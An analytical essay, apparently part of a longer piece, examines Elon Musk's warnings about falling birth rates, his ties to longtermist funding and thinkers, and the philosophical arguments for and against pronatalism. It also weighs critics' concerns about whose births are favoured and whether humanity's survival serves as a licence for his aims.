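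In 2021 the Musk Foundation gave the University of Texas at Austin $10 million, its largest gift to higher education. The College Fix, summarizing a Bloomberg investigation, reports that the foundation's tax filings list the gift's purpose only as "support research programs". Bloomberg used academic documents and interviews with more than a dozen demographers to connect the money to the Population Wellbeing Initiative, the population research group that Dean Spears directs. This is strong evidence that the money went to the group, though the filings do not name it. The university declined to comment, citing Texas law on donor privacy. NDTV reports that Musk also paid for a two-day conference the group held in October 2022, and that the group did not tell the visiting academics about his involvement.

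Longview Philanthropy, which directs donations toward longtermist causes, also gave the group $383,000 in 2021 for work on population decline, according to Slobodian. Musk's gift was about 26 times as large, if all of it went to the group. MacAskill cites Spears and the group's two assistant directors in his notes on population ethics, and all four signed a joint statement on the subject in 2021.

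By the time Musk recommended the book, he and longtermist donors were apparently already funding the same research on falling birth rates. They could have come to fund it independently. Musk had been talking about fertility since at least 2015, and longtermists had their own reasons to ask how many people the future will contain.

### What Bostrom, MacAskill and Singer think of the match

Bostrom takes no credit for Musk's interest in the distant future. In an email to Purdy, he described Musk as "rather inclined to do his own thinking and to reach his own conclusions", and not a follower of any one school. The timing of Musk's warnings about birth rates fits that description. Purdy also notes that Musk had not explicitly identified with anyone else's movement before joining Donald Trump's.

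Soon after *What We Owe the Future* came out, MacAskill told an interviewer he was worried that people would hear of longtermism and think, "That's the Elon Musk worldview." His response to that idea was "no, no, no." He also feared that powerful people would misuse his ideas by taking them much further than he intended.

His objection became more specific in 2025, after Musk had led the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's project to cut federal spending. That February, Musk boasted of "feeding USAID into the wood chipper", referring to the main American foreign aid agency. The administration said it had ended more than 80% of the agency's grants. New Savanna's *About Musk and his destructive rampage* (2025) reproduces an estimate by Brooke Nichols, a global health researcher at Boston University, that the cuts had led to about 300,000 deaths, mostly of children,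 by the end of May.

MacAskill told Purdy that longtermism "isn't about ignoring present-day suffering in favor of speculative futures". He also gave a longtermist reason to oppose the cuts. Protecting the future, he said, depends on international cooperation against global risks, and therefore on the institutions that make it possible.

This is a fair account of *What We Owe the Future*. MacAskill writes there that the ends do not always justify the means, and on the last page he admits he does not know how much people today should sacrifice for future generations. He went further in a 2019 academic paper with the philosopher Hilary Greaves, where they wrote that, when evaluating actions, one could often begin by ignoring their effects over the first hundred or even thousand years. They removed the passage from a later version because, MacAskill explained, they feared it was misleading.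 A reader of the earlier version could reasonably have thought that longtermism ranked foreign aid low. Musk, however, defended the cuts by talking about waste, not longtermism. He also told Rogan that "the fundamental weakness of Western civilization is empathy", though he added that empathy is good if people think it through.

Peter Singer, whose 1972 essay on famine inspired effective altruism, doubted that Musk was acting altruistically. He told Purdy that an altruistic person would have paid more attention to what the cuts were doing to hundreds of millions of people.

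The physicist Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, was more favorable to Musk, saying that people could "quibble about his methods and politics" but that his focus on protecting the long-term future had not changed. Tegmark has known Musk for a decade, though Musk has also funded the institute and advises it. Tegmark's judgment and Singer's are compatible, because a person can care sincerely about whether humanity survives and still give little weight to the people who need help now, although MacAskill's longtermism requires concern for both.

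## Whether longtermism supports Musk's warnings

Musk has praised a longtermist book, but he has never used longtermism to argue for his warnings about birth rates. Others have connected the two. Some philosophers and economists argue that more births would improve the future, either because good lives are good in themselves or because progress depends on people. Critics argue that Musk and the longtermists care mostly about births among certain people, or that Musk can use talk of humanity's survival to justify whatever he wants to do.

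### The argument from value

The simplest argument for more births is that future people count and that adding a good life makes the world better, so more births are better, other things equal. Geruso and Spears defend the second premise in *After the Spike* as the principle that "More Good is Better". In a 2025 review of the book on the Effective Altruism Forum, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell thought the principle should not be controversial. He repeated one of the book's thought experiments. If half the people you know and love had never existed, you would not miss them, but when you compare that world with this one, you are surely right to be glad of the extra lives. He then extended the point to strangers.

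The second premise is the total view, which is not one of longtermism's three premises. Suppose a badly built waste store will poison a child in 2300. A longtermist thinks this harm matters as much as the same harm to a child alive now. But a longtermist can also think that nothing is lost if the child is never born.

People who accept the intuition of neutrality deny that adding happy people makes the world better in itself. They can still regret low birth rates, but only because of the harm to people who live through them, such as old people with nobody to look after them. They can also be longtermists, because they can want to protect future people from harms such as a lasting dictatorship.

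Neutrality has a well-known difficulty. Suppose a couple could have no child, a child with a good life, or the same child with an even better life. If having the child is exactly as good as having none in both cases, then the two lives must be equally good, but the second is better. Defenders can answer that "neither better nor worse" need not mean "equally good". For example, someone torn between two careers may stay torn after one employer offers slightly more pay. This answer preserves the intuition but leaves the options in many population choices unranked.

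The total view has its own problem, the repugnant conclusion that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than ten billion people with excellent lives. In 2021, MacAskill, Spears and 27 other academics and grantmakers signed a joint statement about this problem. Slobodian writes that they declared that the problem should not constrain policy proposals, and that they thereby "jettisoned" the balance between quality and quantity.

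The statement by Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, does not support this account. They agree that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the repugnant conclusion, but they neither endorse nor oppose that conclusion or total utilitarianism, and they do not "support or oppose any population policy". They disagree about why the conclusion is not decisive. Some distrust intuitions about very large numbers, while others doubt that anyone can define a life barely worth living. Slobodian is right that the statement makes the total view easier to hold by weakening the most famous objection to it. But the statement is about how to judge theories, and it ends with a call for philosophers to keep open minds.

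Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist who is now one of the movement's harshest critics, objects to the total view on other grounds. In an interview with Menhard in *An odd and peculiar ideology*, Torres says that utilitarians treat people as containers for value, whereas happiness matters because it is good for people. Torres also says that the total view makes creating happy people a moral obligation. That conclusion also requires the premise that people must always bring about the best outcome they can. Chappell rejects that premise, comparing having a child to donating a kidney, which can do a great deal of good without being a duty.

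Even someone who accepts the total view should care far more about humanity's survival than about this century's births. Torres cites a 1983 estimate by the astronomer Carl Sagan that about 500 trillion people could still live if humanity lasts ten million years. At the present rate of about 140 million births a year, roughly ten billion more people will be born by 2100. Doubling that number would add ten billion lives. Raising humanity's chance of reaching Sagan's 500 trillion by one in 50,000 would add as many on average.

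The comparison would look different if extra births now led to a larger population in every later century. On the total view, making the whole future population 1% larger is worth as much as making survival 1% more likely. But longtermist researchers judged such a lasting effect unlikely in an assessment they posted on the forum in November 2022. Population might recover without help or reach a limit set by resources. The researchers also thought it more likely than not that people will create artificial minds within a thousand years, and the number of those minds would not depend on birth rates. That prediction is very speculative, but either recovery or a resource limit would be enough to make the effect of extra births fade. So on the total view, the strongest reason to worry about low fertility would be that it threatens survival.

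### The argument from progress and survival

MacAskill, Geruso and Spears argue that fewer people would have fewer ideas, and that a stagnant or much smaller world would be more vulnerable. Chappell's review started a debate on the forum, where participants rated how much they agreed that depopulation is bad.

Chappell's favorite chapter of the book gives the example of Kangaroo Mother Care, a way of keeping very small babies warm against a parent's skin. Doctors in Colombia devised it in 1978, many other people refined it, and it now saves babies in India. On this account, progress depends on the number of people even if nobody is exceptionally clever. Other people also make it worthwhile to produce the things one wants. Chappell concludes that depopulation would lower average living standards as well as the total amount of good. This argument has wider appeal than the argument from value,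 because people who accept the intuition of neutrality also have reason to care about the living standards of those who will exist.

Chappell went further and called below-replacement fertility "perhaps the simplest and most probable extinction risk around". Another participant replied that extinction would require current trends to continue long after a shrinking population had transformed society, and that groups with high birth rates would eventually dominate. Chappell answered that it was reasonable to give the highest probability to the only risk currently on course to cause extinction. But he conceded that high-fertility groups were the weakest point in the argument that low fertility would lead to extinction. The current trend is also a poor guide to the probability of extinction, because people would have many centuries to respond.

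A researcher who had helped with the book raised a subtler objection. If people will invent something that destroys them after 200 billion lives' worth of research, adding people now would only make that happen sooner, and the same number of people would live in the end. The researcher called this example oversimplified and still leaned towards thinking depopulation is bad. But the example shows that the argument depends on an assumption about which inventions come first. More research would help if progress would otherwise halt at the point MacAskill fears, with deadly pathogens but no defense against them, but faster progress could be harmful if the worst inventions are still far off.

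The 2022 assessment also questions how much progress over the next century depends on population. It uses the economist Charles Jones's breakdown of American growth, in which output per person has grown by about 2% a year over the past 60 years. Population growth accounts for only 0.3 percentage points of that, and a rising share of people working in research accounts for 0.7. About 1% of Americans do research now, and if that share keeps growing by 2% a year, it would take 90 years to reach 6%. MacAskill is right that the share cannot rise forever, but it can still rise a lot, especially outside rich countries. He and his co-author on the chapter, Leopold Aschenbrenner, put the chance of stagnation before 2100 at 35%, whereas the assessment suggests 5 to 20%.

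Several participants in the 2025 debate thought future generations could deal with the problem, since even the most pessimistic projections show the population growing until about 2050. One gave a good reason to start earlier. As birth rates fall, parents become a smaller share of voters and having children becomes less normal, so politicians have less reason to help families, which could push birth rates down further. If that is right, waiting will make recovery harder. But nobody has yet found a policy that reliably restores replacement fertility, so for now this is mostly a reason to do research.

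Even though the 2022 assessment assumes the total view, it concludes that population growth would be good but falls well short of being a longtermist priority. The assessment does not examine costs in detail, and it acknowledges that very cheap ways of raising fertility might change its conclusion.

### If AI does the research

Chappell says AI could make up for missing people, but would not "gamble the future of civilization on that". Relying on AI is much less of a gamble in 2026 than it was when MacAskill's book came out. AI systems have proved major open problems in mathematics, and they do a growing share of the research at leading AI companies. AI may be slower to replace people in fields that, unlike mathematics, depend on long experiments. But it has decades to improve before falling births greatly reduce the number of scientists.

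Musk's forecasts about AI are even harder to reconcile with this argument. At Davos in January 2026, according to a World Economic Forum transcript, he said AI might be smarter than any human by the end of the year, and smarter than all of humanity together by 2030 or 2031. On that forecast, a child born in 2026 would be four or five when machines overtook all human researchers combined. He also predicted that robots would outnumber people and make so many goods and services that people would run out of things to ask for. He suggested that robots could care for elderly parents, since there are too few young people to do it.

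Greenspun (2024), in *Elon Musk's curious passion for population growth*, had already pointed out that the two beliefs are an odd combination. In his 2021 answer about the Tesla Bot, partly quoted in TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Elon Musk*, Musk called labor "the fundamental constraint" on the economy. Teslarati reports that he then immediately turned to birth rates.

Musk could make the two beliefs consistent in two ways. He may want more births as insurance in case the machines fall short, which is sensible but supports a much weaker warning than the end of civilization. Or he may think that an abundant world with hardly any humans would still be a failure, but he would need a different argument for that, based on the value of human lives or the survival of particular cultures.

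### Whose births?

Critics often suspect that people who voice concern about humanity's numbers really care about which people have children. The Conversation says this of pronatalism in general, which it ties closely to effective altruism and longtermism. Julia Black made a detailed case for this view in Insider in November 2022. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Hipster Eugenics*, her article's original title said billionaires like Musk were trying to save civilization "by having tons of genetically superior kids", and Insider later replaced it with one that did not name him.

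Most of the article is about Malcolm and Simone Collins, a pronatalist couple in Pennsylvania. They calculated that if each of their descendants has eight children for 11 generations, the family will outnumber the present human population. The Collinses see pronatalism as an extension of longtermism and effective altruism, and Simone Collins hoped that their faction would come to dominate effective altruism after Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange failed. An effective altruist who shared the article on the forum wanted nothing to do with them. The Collinses show that longtermism attracts some pronatalists, but they may be drawing conclusions that do not follow from it.

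Black's evidence about Musk is more direct. An unnamed person who had worked closely with Musk said he seriously believed wealth was linked to IQ, and that he urged "all the rich men he knew" to have as many children as possible. This account comes from a single anonymous source, but it fits what Musk told Vance in 2015 about smart people having too few children. Black compares Musk's interest in the film *Idiocracy* with Nick Bostrom's worry that low fertility among talented people could bring down an advanced society. *Dark Shadows under the Ivory Tower* (Cuenca and Caro, 2024) goes further and describes Musk as following Bostrom when he urges rich and supposedly intelligent people to have children.

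The passage they have in mind comes from Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, which says that advanced civilization may depend on having enough "intellectually talented individuals", and that in some places such people seem to have fewer children. Bostrom imagines humanity evolving into a less intelligent but more fertile species. He sees little reason to worry, because IQ scores had been rising, parents might soon be able to choose their children's genes, and evolution is so slow that other developments will make the issue irrelevant first. He lists the danger for completeness and does not urge anyone to have children. Black's parallel is still fair in one respect, since both Bostrom and Musk treat talent as something that differences in fertility could breed out of a population. There is no good evidence that Musk got the idea from Bostrom, and the film is a more obvious source.

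Torres told Black that longtermism itself "implies that really, people in rich countries matter more". The reasoning is that a life's effects on the distant future matter most, and people in rich countries have larger effects because they have more chance to invent things or shape institutions. Torres has identified a real danger, because this reasoning could lead a longtermist to favor people in rich countries, even though it does not make their happiness more valuable in itself. But the reasoning depends on an assumption about who can contribute. One participant in the 2025 debate observed that poverty keeps most of the world out of research. A longtermist who wants more scientists could therefore prioritize schools in poor countries over births in rich ones.

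Where someone wants to encourage births is a useful test of whether they care about births impartially. On the total view, equally good lives count the same wherever they begin, so someone who only wanted more good lives would encourage births wherever that costs least. Another participant suggested that encouraging births in Uzbekistan might cost a tiny fraction of what it costs in South Korea. Musk mostly warns about places such as Italy, Japan and Singapore, partly because their birth rates are so low, but he also speaks of what the world would lose if their cultures disappeared.

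Slobodian's main example is Musk's appearance in Rome. Asked about immigration, Musk said "we don't want Italy as a culture to disappear", and added that Italy was its people rather than its buildings. Slobodian takes this to imply that newcomers could never be true Italians. Musk did not say this, and immigrants' children can carry on a culture. But he was answering a question about immigration in front of a hard-right audience, and he did not say that newcomers could become Italian. The remark is at least evidence that he cares about something other than the number of human beings.

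Slobodian and Black have found a preference for some people's births in Musk's remarks and among some of his admirers, but their findings are much weaker evidence about longtermists, and they have not shown that longtermism requires such a preference. Black writes that MacAskill has never explicitly endorsed pronatalism, although his book gives people reasons to have children. Geruso and Spears reject coercion, which addresses worries about methods but does not show whose births they value. Their model is better evidence on that point because it treats births in every country alike. Chappell, himself an immigrant, favors more immigration and asks readers not to confuse global depopulation with the far right's obsession with race.

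### Survival as a license

Slobodian also argues that such high stakes let Musk justify anything. "Everything is permitted when the alternative is zero civilisation," he writes, and he calls Musk's favorite phrase, that without humans there is no humanity, "the ultimate licence". Cuenca and Caro similarly argue that the mission of Musk's companies, to improve and extend human life, is "only a veneer" over private interests. They point out that the companies had received an estimated $4.9 billion in government subsidies by 2015, and argue that Tesla protects the private car when buses, trains and bicycles would do more for the climate.

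Torres notes that under longtermism, a tiny chance of helping an astronomically large future population can outweigh certain relief for 1.3 billion people in poverty, and fears that a true believer might one day kill for the sake of utopia. MacAskill denies that the ends always justify the means, so his longtermism does not permit such killing. But a person can still claim an enormous expected benefit for whatever he already wanted to do, because almost any project might slightly improve humanity's chances and nobody can measure such small effects.

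The other part is about Musk's motives, and his conduct could count for or against it. If survival were only an excuse, one would expect his conclusions always to match his interests, and he would stop warning of a danger once doing so became inconvenient. There is some evidence of the first. At Davos he said the overall goal of his companies was to maximize the chance that civilization has a great future, which makes it hard to separate their success from humanity's. A shortage of young people is also a selling point for a company that makes robots to do their work.

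The history of Musk's warnings is evidence against the idea that they serve his business interests. He was talking about birth rates by 2015, years before Tesla had a robot to sell, and he has kept doing so while predicting that machines will provide for everyone. He also spent $10 million on population research with no obvious profit, although that was a small sum for him. It would count strongly in his favor if he gave up something valuable to raise birth rates, or supported a policy that helped families and hurt his companies. Using low birth rates to demand an exemption from a law or a larger share of a company would count against him. He has come closer to that with Mars, which he gave as a reason for wanting a larger pay package. With birth rates, he has mostly told people to have more children, which requires no special treatment for him or his companies.
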